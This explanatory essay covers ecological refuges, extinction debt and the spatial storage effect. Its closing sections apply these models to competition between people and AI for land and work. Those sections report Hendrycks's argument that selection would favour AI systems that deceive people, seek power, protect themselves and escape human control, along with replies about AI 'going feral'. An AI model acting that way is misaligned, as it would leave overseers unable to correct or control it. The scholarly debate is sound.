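Neighbouring refuges can restock one another after local extinctions if seeds or animals travel between them. Ten refuges of ten patches each may hold a species far longer than any one of them could, provided that each empty refuge is recolonized before the others lose the species too. Total area is a poor guide to whether this happens. Records for the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly of small dry meadows, cover 4,415 meadows grouped into 125 networks. About three quarters of these networks fall below the threshold for long-term persistence. In the rest, the layout and quality of the meadows predicted how large and lasting the populations were, but total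 area did not. This case does not involve competitors, but local extinction and recolonization work the same way.

Harrison notes that when competition is strong, an intermediate degree of isolation may let more species persist than a highly connected landscape would. Distance between patches slows the stronger competitor as well as the weaker one. This hardly matters for an absolute refuge, where the stronger competitor cannot live anyway. But distance may be the only thing that keeps it out of a conditional refuge, so a corridor built to help the weaker species could let in the stronger one.

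### When the stronger competitor gets in

Even a large, well-connected refuge that completely excludes the superior competitor today can fail if that competitor becomes able to use it. Invasive plants sometimes change after they arrive, because individual plants adjust to the new conditions or the population evolves. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, cite strong evidence of this for some species and conclude that an invader's effects on native plants change over time.

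A refuge can also change. European annual grasses have taken over most Californian grassland, but they are scarce on serpentine outcrops, where the soil holds too few nutrients for them. Nitrogen from smog now fertilizes some of these soils, which can let exotic grasses spread quickly. Rain can also help them spread. *Long term data reveal complex dynamics in grassland* reports that, in plots followed for about twenty years, the introduced grass *Bromus hordeaceus* repeatedly invaded the serpentine and increased greatly after both major El Niño events. A 31-year record shows that it also receded again. Serpentine is therefore closer to a conditional refuge from *Bromus* for the native plants, one that has lasted because the wet spells ended.

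A stronger species can weaken a refuge by constantly arriving there, even if it never establishes itself. Suppose that species 1 dies out in refuge patches before it can send out propagules, but that one in ten of its propagules landing on a patch of species 2 destroys the population there before dying out. If species 1 would hold 90% of the landscape without a refuge, and c₂ is 0.2, the refuge that species 2 needs grows from 48% of the landscape to about 61%. The effect is strongest in small refuges, because species 1 holds more of the landscape around them and so sends more propagules into them.

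### Extinction debt

When a refuge becomes too small or too isolated, the species in it declines gradually. In the example where both species have a colonization rate of 0.2, species 2 needs a refuge of 19%. With a refuge of 15%, species 2, when rare, would decline by about 1.5% a year, halving about every 45 years.

The species' eventual disappearance is then part of an extinction debt, as in Tilman and colleagues' model of habitat destruction. Invasion can create the same debt, because ground that a superior competitor occupies is often effectively lost to the inferior one. Ecologists call the process in which these species die out "relaxation."

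Species in an extinction debt are certain to die out only if conditions stay the same. People may still save them by enlarging the refuge, reconnecting its parts or removing the competitor before the last population dies out, which is why ecologists care how long these extinctions take.

Extinction debts are difficult to detect early. *Exposing the mechanism and timing of impact of nonindigenous species* describes simulations of *Cerithidea*, the horn snail whose parasites Mordecai and colleagues studied, after the arrival of *Batillaria*, a snail that eats the same food. The settings guaranteed that *Cerithidea* would be extinct within 90 years, but most of the indicators tracked, which included its density, growth and egg production, took at least 25 years to change detectably. By then the invader had reached more than 3,000 snails per square metre. A monitoring programme that waited for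 a clear decline would have used up more than a quarter of the time before extinction.

### Wildflowers among European grasses

The most direct study of refuges and extinction debt under competition concerns those Californian grasslands, where native annual flowers survive mainly in patches of poor soil scattered among the European grasses. Catford and colleagues noted that known plant extinctions caused by introduced competitors are rare, and some ecologists take this as a sign that such refuges are enough. In *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, Gilbert and Levine (2013) asked whether the refuges could support the native species in the long run.

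The researchers combined field experiments with a model of many linked populations. Live Science's *Survival Odds Grim for Native Plants Fighting Invaders* describes some of the fieldwork, at the Sedgwick Reserve near Santa Barbara. They sowed several native species, including the yellow-flowered annual *Lasthenia californica*, among native and exotic grasses. Seedlings generally did poorly among the exotics, and in one plot of wild oats no native flowers grew. Gilbert said the natives do well in poor patches only because "it is so crappy for the invasives".

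Invasion made the native species much less likely to persist, in two ways. It shrank the refuges, so each held fewer plants, produced less seed and was more likely to lose its population. It also made the ground between refuges harder to cross. Before the invasion, seeds that fell between good patches could grow into small populations, which sent seed on to the next good patch. Ecologists call such populations sinks, because they could not have lasted without new arrivals.

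Gilbert and Levine (2010) reported early results from the same project in *Transforming Landscapes*. They estimated that losing the sink populations cut the colonization rates of some native species by up to 90%. The best habitat produced up to three times as much seed as poor habitat, and the grasses had invaded the best habitat most heavily, so the native plants lost more than the area of invaded land would suggest. A refuge is often poor habitat that stronger competitors have not taken, so each hectare of it supports fewer individuals than a hectare of the land they lost.

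The patch formula shows both effects. In the example with a 19% refuge, more than half of species 2's successors came from temporary populations on ordinary ground. If the winner fills that ground completely, the refuge that seemed sufficient is far too small to sustain species 2.

Where the model predicted that a native species would die out, extinction could take hundreds of years. Europeans brought these grasses to California only a few centuries ago, and many invasions elsewhere are much younger. Gilbert and Levine concluded that in many parts of the world, too little time has passed to see the full impact of plant invasions on native species.

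Downey and Richardson reached a similar view from a broader review. They found many local losses of native plants, but no extinction of a native plant species that ecologists could attribute entirely to introduced plants. In one New Zealand study, 24% of the native plant species had disappeared after 26 years of invasion by the vine *Clematis vitalba*. Extinction can be slow because some seeds can survive in the soil for centuries after the last adult plant has died. Downey and Richardson therefore propose judging invasions by how far native species have moved towards extinction, starting with populations in which deaths exceed births and arrivals.

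Sceptics also point out that introduced species have usually added to the number of species in an area. That and the rarity of extinctions are consistent with either an extinction debt or refuges that work. The evidence for a debt in California comes from Gilbert and Levine, who estimated how well native plants grow, seed and spread, and found that some species' rates are too low for them to persist. Checking this directly would take centuries, so the result depends on the model and on whether a few seasons of experiments give typical rates. They may not, because wet and dry years matter a great deal in these grasslands, as *Bromus* shows.

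It is also uncertain what confines the native flowers to poor soil. In a five-year experiment on a Californian serpentine grassland, native flowers became scarcer as soil fertility rose, but a single sowing increased their numbers. Burning or mowing helped them only when researchers also sowed seed. The natives were therefore missing from some places partly because their seeds had not arrived, not only because the grasses would have outcompeted them. This is encouraging for conservation, since people can move seeds. Gilbert suggested creating corridors of suitable habitat between the remaining native patches, which would also help seeds spread.

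Refuges in varied ground seem to help native species in the meantime. Davies, Chesson and colleagues (2005), in *Spatial heterogeneity explains the scale dependence of the native–exotic diversity relationship*, counted 118 native and 45 exotic species at 96 sites in a patchy serpentine grassland north of San Francisco. Square metres with more exotic species had fewer native ones, as you would expect if they exclude each other. But among the largest areas compared, those with more exotic species also had more native ones. Both groups had the most species where soil depth, soil nitrogen and slope direction varied most, whereas average conditions made no difference. Refuges would produce this pattern, but so would ground where the exotics are present but grow less well. The survey also can't show how many of the native species counted are part of an extinction debt.

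### How quickly the debt is paid

Evidence on the speed of extinction comes mostly from habitat fragments, such as islands that rising seas cut off or patches of forest left among fields. They resemble refuges whose surroundings the stronger competitor has filled completely. A 2016 meta-analysis of 43 studies, with 385 observations of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants, compared the number of species soon after a fragment was cut off with the number found later. It used the difference to estimate a half-life, the time by which half of the original species are gone.

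Half-lives were longer in larger fragments for every group. For all groups except invertebrates, the half-life rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the loss, so four times as many individuals per species meant about twice the half-life. The estimated half-life for tropical birds was 351 years in a fragment of 10 square kilometres, and the same scaling gives about 2,500 years for 1,000 square kilometres.

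The first extinctions come much sooner. The model predicts one in less than ten years in the 10-square-kilometre fragment, and after about 32 years in a fragment a hundred times larger. A large refuge therefore gives the most vulnerable species little time, although it gives the average species a great deal.

Losses also slow over time. If species disappeared at a constant rate per species, the smaller fragment would lose three quarters of its bird species in two half-lives, or about 700 years, and 90% in about 1,170 years. On the curve that fitted the data better, those losses take about 850 and 1,800 years. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* found the same pattern of rapid early losses followed by slow ones in a model whose species occupy different niches, so the pattern does not depend on the assumption in earlier models that all species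 are identical. A refuge in which extinctions have become rare may therefore still be losing species.

The half-lives are rough estimates. Most studies have only two counts of species, and where nobody had recorded the original number, the meta-analysis assumed that each fragment once held every species now found in any of the fragments. This exaggerates the losses if some fragments never held all those species. The model also treats the fragments as completely cut off, but many refuges still exchange a few individuals.

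How long an extinction debt stays hidden depends heavily on generation time. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* compared 147 grassland remnants across Europe. The number of long-lived specialist plant species matched the past landscape better than the present one, which indicates an extinction debt. Specialist butterflies showed no debt after about 40 years, probably because they had already lost the species that the smaller habitat could not support. Forty years is many generations for a butterfly but may be less than one for a long-lived plant, so the same refuge can sustain one species while another slowly dies out there.

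## The spatial storage effect

A weaker species can also gain from places where the stronger competitor is present but grows poorly. This is the spatial storage effect, and it requires neither faster spread nor a refuge.

Towers, Bowler and colleagues list three requirements for the spatial storage effect in *Requirements for the spatial storage effect are weakly evident for common species* (2020). First, species must respond differently to places, as when one germinates best in clay and another in sand. Second, when a species is common, it must face the strongest competition where it does best, mainly because its own kind crowd those places. Third, its growth in good places must make up for its losses in bad ones, which happens automatically if seeds or animals move between the two.

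The storage effect gets its name from its temporal version, in which long-lived adults or resistant seeds carry a species through bad years. Johnson and Hastings argue in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) that the effect has little to do with this kind of storage. Chesson extended the theory from time to space in *General theory of competitive coexistence in spatially-varying environments* (2000) and expected the spatial version to be more common.

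### Two species in two habitats

Snyder and Chesson (2003), in *Local dispersal can facilitate coexistence in the presence of permanent spatial heterogeneity*, study the effect with a lottery like the one for vacated patches under replacement competition. In their model the plants are annuals, so every site becomes vacant each year, and a seed's chance of winning a site depends on where it lands.

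Suppose half the sites are sunny and half are shaded. Each site has room for one plant, and all seeds spread evenly over the landscape. Each site goes to a species in proportion to its seeds there multiplied by its suitability for that habitat. Species A and B set equally many seeds and have these suitabilities:

| | Sun | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 4 | 1 |
| Species B | 1 | 2 |

If A fills the landscape, its seeds just replace their parents in both habitats. A B seed has a quarter of an A seed's chance in the sun and twice its chance in the shade. When rare, B therefore multiplies each year by

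½(1/4 + 2/1) = 1.125.

If B fills the landscape instead, a rare A population multiplies by ½(4/1 + 1/2) = 2.25. Both species increase when rare, so they coexist, even though A's average suitability is 2.5 and B's is 1.5.

Growth when rare does not always show whether a species will persist. Johnson and Hastings point to species that need company to grow, which fail this test but can persist once they are common, and to newcomers that succeed at first but are later excluded. Neither problem arises here. From any starting mixture, A ends up with five sixths of the sites and B with one sixth. B wins about 29% of the shaded sites and 5% of the sunny ones. B is the better competitor in the shade but remains a minority there because most of the seeds that arrive are A's.

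If B's suitability for shade falls from 2 to 1.5, B is still the better competitor there, but when rare it multiplies by ½(1/4 + 1.5/1) = 0.875 each year, so its population halves about every five years until it is gone. To persist, B must gain enough in the shade to make up for its losses in the sun, which here requires a suitability for shade above 1.75. Even with its original suitability of 2, B needs shade on more than 43% of the landscape.

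The B that dies out would persist if it produced more than about 1.14 times as many seeds as A, and A persists as long as B produces fewer than about 2.33 times as many. On varied ground, then, the two species can coexist at any ratio between those values. In the earlier lottery, where all patches were alike, two species could coexist only if their scores matched exactly.

B must outcompete A in at least one habitat, once seed numbers are taken into account. B's growth when rare is an average of its odds against A in the two habitats, and that average can't exceed 1 unless B's odds exceed 1 in at least one habitat. Trade differs because a party that is worse at everything can still gain by specializing in its comparative advantage.

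A refuge is the limiting case in which A's suitability for shade falls to zero. The table shows results for the version of B that would otherwise die out, which has suitabilities of 1 and 1.5.

| A's suitability for shade | Yearly growth of B when rare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 1.625 |
| 0.1 | 7.625 |
| 0 | limited only by B's own seed output |

A on its own fills the shade as long as its suitability there is above zero, however badly it grows. If its suitability is zero, the shade is empty and the formula divides by zero, because it assumes that every site has competing seeds. In an empty refuge, each B seed that can grow takes a site, so B persists if enough of its seeds land there to replace the parent plants. For a refuge covering a share r of the landscape, this is roughly the condition r > m/c₂ from the previous section, with m = 1 because annuals die every year.

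### Competition where it hurts most

B can persist because A competes hardest where A does best. When A fills the landscape, a seed faces four times as much competition in the sun as in the shade. A is also better suited to the sun, so most of its advantage there goes into competing with other A plants. A rare B does best in the shade, where competition is weak.

Covariance measures this. It is the average, over all places, of the product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive if the two tend to be high in the same places. A's suitability and the competition it meets are both 1.5 above their means in the sun and 1.5 below them in the shade, so their covariance is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. B's suitability is 0.5 below its mean in the sun and 0.5 above it in the shade, so its covariance with the same competition is −0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75.

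In Chesson's notation, E is the effect of a place on a species' growth and C is the growth lost there to competition. (This capital C has nothing to do with the colonization rate c.) If places differ only a little, a species' growth in one of them, beyond what it needs to replace itself, is approximately

E − C + γEC.

The factor γ (gamma) measures how much the effects of place and competition depend on each other. In the lottery it is negative, because competition reduces a species' growth more in a good place, where there is more growth to lose. Averaged over the landscape, the last term becomes γ cov(E, C). Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) derive this step by step in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, with the opposite sign for C.

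The storage effect, written ΔI, is the difference this term makes between a rare species i and a common resident r. If γ is the same for both, then

ΔI = γ[cov(Eᵢ, Cᵢ) − cov(Eᵣ, Cᵣ)].

When γ is negative, the rare species benefits whenever its covariance is smaller than the common species', even if neither is positive. If γ were zero, the effects of place and competition would add up, and it wouldn't matter where the competition occurred.

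The example also shows how the storage effect can offset a difference in average fitness. The geometric mean of each species' two suitabilities is 2 for A and about 1.41 for B. In a uniform landscape with those values, a rare B would multiply by 1.41/2 = 0.71 a year and die out. Variation between the habitats raises that rate by a factor of 1.59, to 1.125. It raises the rate for a rare A by the same factor, from 1.41 to 2.25. The difference in average fitness helps A as much as it hurts B, but variation helps whichever species is rare, so Chesson would call it a stabilizing mechanism.

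### Gathering in good places

So far seeds have spread evenly, so a rare B is no denser in the shade than in the sun. Most real seeds fall near the parent. B would then build up in the shade, where it multiplies, and waste fewer seeds in the sun. Ecologists call the resulting gain fitness-density covariance, or growth-density covariance. Snyder and Chesson write the growth of the whole population as

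average of λ + cov(λ, ν),

where λ (lambda) is a species' growth in a place and ν (nu) is its density there divided by its average density. The storage effect is part of the first term and the gain from gathering is the second. If B's seeds blew everywhere, the storage effect would remain and the gain from gathering would vanish.

The B with a shade suitability of 1.5 dies out when all its seeds spread evenly over both habitats. It persists if a fixed share of more than a quarter stays in the habitat where the seeds formed and the rest spread evenly. If half stay, about 72% of its seeds end up in the shade, and a rare B multiplies by 1.15 a year. The average over the two habitats accounts for 0.875 of that, as before, and the concentration of seeds in the shade adds the remaining 0.27.

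Johnson and Hastings describe fitness-density covariance as a combination of many older explanations, including the competition–colonization trade-off. The trade-off fits because the weaker species in the patch model lives only where the stronger one is absent, which is also the only place it can grow. In *How the Spatial Scales of Dispersal, Competition, and Environmental Heterogeneity Interact*, Snyder and Chesson (2004) also count Levine and Rees's simulated annuals as examples of this covariance, along with Amarasekare and Nisbet's model in which a refuge supplies immigrants to a shared habitat.

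Whether differences between places let species coexist depends on which part of a plant's life varies. In 2000 Muko and Iwasa showed for the lottery model that, if seeds spread evenly, differences in death rates can let species coexist but differences in seed output cannot. Seeds from a rich place scatter everywhere, so high seed output does not make that place more crowded than others. Where adults survive well, however, few sites fall vacant, and seedlings compete fiercely for them. Snyder and Chesson expected that variation in seed output could also sustain coexistence if seeds stayed close to home and crowded the rich places. Sources classify the survival case differently. *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect* (2022) attributes it to fitness-density covariance and finds no storage effect in it, at least in some simple models.

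### Distances that matter

Gathering adds almost nothing unless good ground extends farther than seeds usually travel. Snyder and Chesson's 2003 formula covers any pattern of habitat and any form of dispersal, provided the differences between places are small. If the land changes from good to bad and back over ten times the typical dispersal distance, the gain from gathering is roughly eight to ten times the storage effect, and doubling the length of the cycle about quadruples the gain. Rare long flights hardly matter, which helps field workers because those flights are the hardest part of dispersal to measure.

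In one of their cases, one species sets twice as many seeds as the other. The two can't coexist if seeds spread everywhere, but they can if dispersal is short compared with the width of the habitats.

All this assumes that good places stay good. In 1985 Comins and Noble modeled places that each changed over time independently of the others. They found that species coexisted only if they dispersed much farther than the scale on which the environment varied. An animal that breeds in carrion or puddles has to send some offspring far away, because their birthplace will soon be useless.

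Plants also compete over a distance, through spreading roots or shared insects, and Snyder and Chesson's 2004 model includes this. If two species prefer different places, the storage effect is strongest when competition between them is short-range, because a rare species growing in its preferred places then escapes the other species' crowds nearby. If they prefer the same places, they can still coexist as long as the common species competes with its own kind at short range and with the rare one over a wide area. For example, a rare plant with spreading roots in good clay soil would face the average competition across the crowded clay and the emptier ground around it, while a common plant with a taproot would face only the competition in the crowded clay.

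Two coexisting species may also persist through different mechanisms. Snyder and Chesson imagine a dandelion-like plant with winged seeds that prefers sand, and a lupine-like plant with heavy seeds that prefers clay and has a mobile insect enemy. When the lupine is rare, it benefits from being concentrated on clay, where its seeds stay. The dandelion's seeds spread too far for it to concentrate this way, but it benefits from the storage effect and from uneven competition, since its faster growth on open ground outweighs its losses on crowded ground.

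In the model, varied habitat helps most when it varies at an intermediate scale. Plants average out very fine variation because their roots and seeds extend beyond a single patch. When habitats are much larger than the distance over which plants compete, the common species' density no longer follows the differences between habitats, and the rare species finds fewer gaps.

### Why many species are hard to keep

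In theory the storage effect can maintain any number of species, provided each has places that favour it, but a rare species' growth advantage shrinks quickly as species are added. Suppose there are n equally common habitats and n species, each with a suitability of 2 in its own habitat and 1 in the others. If seeds spread evenly, a species that becomes rare multiplies by 1 + 1/n² a year, which means it grows by 25% with two species, 4% with five and 1% with ten. A species that sets 2% fewer seeds than the rest would easily persist beside one competitor but die out among nine.

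Some kinds of spatial variation can't produce a storage effect. *Resource competition and coexistence in heterogeneous metacommunities* (Schoolmaster 2013) models plants that compete for a single resource, such as a soil nutrient, whose supply differs from patch to patch. All the species grow best in the same patches, where the resource is plentiful, so the storage effect is zero and only fitness-density covariance remains.

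The spatial storage effect arises because rich patches export more seeds than they receive. The best competitor therefore uses up less of the resource in a rich patch than it would if its seeds stayed there. A weaker competitor can live on what is left, but only if it keeps more of its own seeds in the patch. This reverses the competition–colonization trade-off. When Schoolmaster added species one at a time, at most two coexisted, one that kept all its seeds in the patch and one that spread them all. Simulations with many species competing at once also ended with no more than two.

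The limit applies to variation in one resource. Non-resource factors such as soil type or acidity can suit different species in different places, and field studies hint at this contrast. Schoolmaster sorted the factors in a 2009 review by Lundholm and found that plant diversity was significantly related to variation in 49 of 69 non-resource factors, but in only 2 of 7 resource factors. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the average effect across the studies in the review was not significantly different from zero.

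### Tests in the field

To measure a storage effect directly, researchers must sow each species over varied ground, both when it is rare and when it is common, with its competitors at their usual density. This soon becomes unmanageable as species are added. By 2018 more than 350 works had cited Chesson's paper on the spatial theory, yet Barabás and colleagues knew of only one published study that had used his method to measure the effect.

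That study, *New methods for quantifying the spatial storage effect* (Sears and Chesson, 2007), used neighbourhood competition experiments on desert annuals, in which plants grow with and without their neighbours. The experiments measure E as how well a plant does alone, and C as how much worse it does with neighbours. Towers and colleagues report the main result, that the covariance between E and C significantly limited the yield of *Erodium cicutarium*, an abundant species, across the reserve. The theory predicts this for a common species, but the result doesn't show that rare species there avoid the same limitation.

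Towers and colleagues extended the approach to eleven common annuals in a woodland in Western Australia. For each species they marked out 16 one-square-metre patches, covering a range of tree cover, leaf litter and fallen wood. In each patch they cleared the neighbours within 7.5 centimetres of three plants, left the neighbours of three others in place, and counted the seeds. Only five of the 33 combinations of species and environmental factor showed a significant relation with seed output, and chance alone would produce one or two. Just one species, the invasive grass *Pentameris airoides*, showed a significant positive covariance between environment and competition (0.21, P = 0.04). With eleven species tested, the chance of at least one such result is roughly two in five even if no species has a real effect.

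The study's conditions may have hidden some of the pattern. The plants grew where the species already lived, so places where a species had died out long ago were missing. The year was unusually wet, which may have evened out differences between shaded and open ground. Towers and colleagues note that the eleven species rarely shared a patch, which suggests that they do respond differently to something. Six of the eleven set fewer seeds when surrounded by more of their own kind, but this effect was no stronger in the better places.

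A Californian dissertation, *Causes and consequences of competition in spatially variable environments for plant coexistence*, found more support in 24 annual species in a serpentine grassland. The species responded differently to variation in the environment and in competition, depending on their traits, and competition was stronger at sites that were otherwise favourable. Both findings are consistent with a storage effect. They show that conditions the effect requires are present, but not how much it adds to the growth of rare species. In a separate experiment with eight species, the places where a plant grew were often a poor guide to how well it performed there. This weakens the inference that species that seldom share a patch prefer different conditions.

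The effect can also be negative. Li and Chesson (2015), in *Spatial and temporal scale dependence in species coexistence*, reported on desert winter annuals at a conference. They manipulated density and competition for a few species over two years and measured the outcome at several scales, from a plant's neighbourhood to the whole landscape. In the first year, the storage effect worked against coexistence at the subhabitat scale but was absent at larger scales. In the second year, it was absent at the subhabitat scale too. The effect can't be negative in the simple lottery, because variation there always helps a rare species. A negative value means rare species met relatively more competition in their good places than common species did in theirs.

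Measurement adds to the difficulty because researchers often measure conditions such as light once for a whole plot but record growth plant by plant (Journal of Ecology Blog, *Competition and coexistence*, 2026). They therefore miss differences within the plot that the plants respond to.

Variable conditions can also help species coexist through another mechanism, relative nonlinearity, in which species differ in how sharply their growth responds to competition, so fluctuations favour some more than others. *Interannual rainfall variability promotes species coexistence primarily through relative nonlinearity* (2026) describes a greenhouse experiment with eight annual plants from old fields in southern China, grown under constant rainfall and rainfall that varied over time rather than across space. As the title indicates, variable rainfall helped the species coexist mainly in this way.

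## Do the trade-off and the storage effect carry over to humans and AI?

The patch model requires sites, occupants that spread and lose sites, and a competitor that usually wins, but no biological details. Anyone who applies it to people and AI has to say what the sites, occupants and usual winner are.

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI system Claude, Bardi starts from Gause's test-tube experiments and treats land as the contested resource. He expects AI systems to draw most of their electricity from solar panels, which would cover ground that people need for crops. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) adds water and energy to the contested resources and cites Virginia, where data centres have been replacing cornfields. People and AI systems also compete for paid work, which is how most people get food and land.

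| Term | Land and energy | Paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A site with room and power for a data centre, a farm or a village | A task that someone will pay for |
| Colonization | Building on a vacant site | Taking up a new task |
| Displacement | A data centre or solar farm replaces a farm or village | An AI system replaces a worker |
| Local extinction | A site falls vacant because its power, parts, soil or water fail | The task disappears, or whoever did it stops |

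The superior competitor is harder to identify. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. When a data centre replaces a farm today, a company has outbid a farmer. AI would be a competitor in its own right if AI systems chose where to build, or if companies expanded them so single-mindedly that it didn't matter who chose. Suppose one of these happened, and AI won every site it contested with people.

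### Could people be the faster colonizers?

People could then persist the way weeds persist among perennials, under four conditions. AI would have to leave some sites vacant. People would have to reach vacant sites faster than AI does, by a factor of more than 1/(1 − p₁*), where p₁* is the share of sites AI occupies at equilibrium. They would have to hold each site long enough to send out settlers from it. And AI's strength in contests would have to make it slower to reach vacant sites, or people would lose their lead as AI improved.

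Speed is the easiest of these to check. Copying an AI model's files takes minutes, but every running copy needs chips, and the chips need buildings, cooling and power. Whichever of these takes longest to add limits how fast AI can spread. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025.

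World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, a rate that would double the population in about 33 years. Even if every woman had ten children who all survived, and generations were 25 years apart, doubling would take about 11 years.

Suppose that AI-held sites doubled once a year while AI was rare, a little slower than the figures above, and that sites fell vacant on average once in 50 years whoever held them (m = 0.02). AI's colonization rate would be about 0.71 a year, and AI would settle at 97% of all sites. People would have to spread about 36 times as fast as AI to persist, but with ten children per woman they would spread about an eighth as fast as AI. For any m that is the same for both sides, people would have to spread faster than AI, because the required ratio, 1/(1 − p₁*), is always above 1.

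People would not have time to raise those children either, because under the same assumptions AI would take over a human settlement after about 17 months on average.

The vacant 3% is probably too high as well. It depends on AI's colonists landing at random, but a company or an AI system surveys sites before it builds. If every new data centre went to a vacant site as long as one remained, AI would fill the whole landscape, and people could not persist however fast they colonized.

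People might persist by holding sites longer than AI does, even if they spread more slowly. Data centres need spare parts and steady power, while a village can get by on much less. But if people lost sites only to AI and spread an eighth as fast as it did, they would persist only if AI eventually occupied less than a ninth of the landscape. With a colonization rate of 0.71 per year, AI would stay that scarce only if its sites failed at least every 19 months or so.

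People don't have the colonizer's advantage in paid work either. A chip already running can switch to a new task as soon as someone loads the software, while a person may need years of training. People reach new tasks first only where AI cannot yet do them or has no spare capacity.

AI's current growth cannot continue for long, however. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) estimates that all AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The world uses roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. At one doubling a year, AI would need all of it in eight or nine years, so growth has to slow unless the world builds power plants far faster. Chips are another limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing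 capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These limits could stop AI well short of 97% of sites, but they don't help people colonize sites any faster.

### A crop or a weed

These growth figures measure what people build. Chip factories, construction crews and investors supply every new data centre, regardless of how many AI systems already exist. In the patch model, this is h, the outside supply that Catford and colleagues gave introduced plants, which lets a species escape the trade-off between competing and spreading. People also repair the hardware and keep the power on, which lowers AI's local extinction rate.

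Catford and colleagues give the example of the Monterey pine, which has a tiny native range in California and Mexico, where wildfires, mistletoe and disease hold it back. Foresters have planted more than 4 million hectares of it around the world, and it has spread from these plantations into native vegetation across much of the Southern Hemisphere. Catford and colleagues expect the most harm from introduced species that compete strongly, live much like the natives and are intensively cultivated. AI fits that description well, since developers build it to do what people do. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers invasive species a better analogy for AI than predators, which occupy a different niche from their prey.

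Unlike the pine, AI does not yet reproduce without people. It is closer to a crop, because it would decline as its chips wore out if people stopped building and repairing data centres. An AI that could mine metals, make chips and run power plants without human help could spread on its own, as a weed does.

People displaced by AI fare about the same whether it spreads by itself, like a weed, or is planted by others, like a crop. In the patch model, people can increase when rare if their colonization rate is above m/(1 − p₁*)², whether AI's colonists come from its own sites or from outside. With m = 0.02, a human population growing as fast as the world's did in the 1960s could persist only if AI held less than about 30% of the landscape. With ten children per woman, the limit would be about 51%. If AI spreads only where people put it, however, its makers can decide how much of the landscape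 it takes.

### Where people do relatively better

The spatial storage effect could protect people only if AI crowded itself in the places where it does best and people had places where they do relatively better.

Bardi's essay describes such places. Solar panels work badly in wet tropical forests, in monsoon regions and at high latitudes, and best in flat, sunny deserts, where few people have ever lived. Bardi estimates that 30–40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. He compares the boundary to a treeline, above which grass survives because trees cannot.

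His comparison fits a refuge better than it fits this land. Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but panels work under clouds, and Bardi concedes that people's side could be covered with them too. For people to persist there through the storage effect, they would have to beat AI outright. Suppose the lottery has two equally common habitats, and AI has a suitability of 100 in the desert and 50 in the forest, while people have 1 in the desert and 10 in the forest. AI's advantage falls from a hundredfold in the desert to fivefold in the forest, yet people, when rare, would multiply by only ½(1/100 + 10/50) = 0.105 in each round. To persist, they would need a suitability of almost 100 in the forest, about twice AI's.

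AI doesn't seem to crowd itself most where it does best either, which the storage effect would require. Data centres strain power and water supplies where they cluster, as *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* notes, but their human neighbours share the strain. Chips sell on a world market, so a shortage limits AI everywhere, not especially where it does best. Scarce chips could still protect people by keeping AI's total numbers low, but only until chips became plentiful enough for land or energy to limit AI instead.

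Bardi is optimistic mainly because solar panels receive more sunlight in space. A panel in orbit near the Earth receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He thinks AI systems would use their limited minerals where panels yield most and leave most of the Earth alone. People would then live in smaller numbers, with simpler technology, in a world stripped of its best ores. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* offers a similar hope based on the history of life. Bacteria survived the rise of animals and plants, and some now live in animals' guts.

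This argument works if AI is short of minerals or panels, because any it used on Earth would be more productive in orbit. If it is short of neither, space could make things worse for humans. Just as seeds from the sunny half swamped the shade in the earlier lottery, AI systems that prospered in orbit could use resources from there to take land on Earth that is too poor to support them by itself.

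### Is AI evolving?

The patch model does not explain why AI would compete with people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will lead it to do so. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, pass on their traits, and some traits leave more copies than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, since designs differ, developers copy successful ones, and companies and armies drop those that fall behind. Hendrycks gives the example of two AI agents, one told never to break the law and the other told only not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will generally do better, and the companies that use it will gain an advantage over the rest. He expects the winners to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves, traits he calls selfish. In his view, making some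 AI systems safe would not be enough, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek by keeping aggressive ones from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. AI lineages also mix, because companies borrow each other's ideas, and engineers redesign whole systems at once. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, which they call "going feral".

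Hendrycks thinks AI will escape human control in this way, as competition pushes companies to cut oversight and AI systems eventually develop their own successors. Boudry and Friederich answer that if AI systems redesigned themselves, they would do so with foresight, so their evolution would not be blind. That counts against the claim that selection must make them selfish, but an AI that plans its own growth might still need the land people live on.

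More recent work also concerns control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a new paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AI's reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They warn that AI capable of evolving might become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

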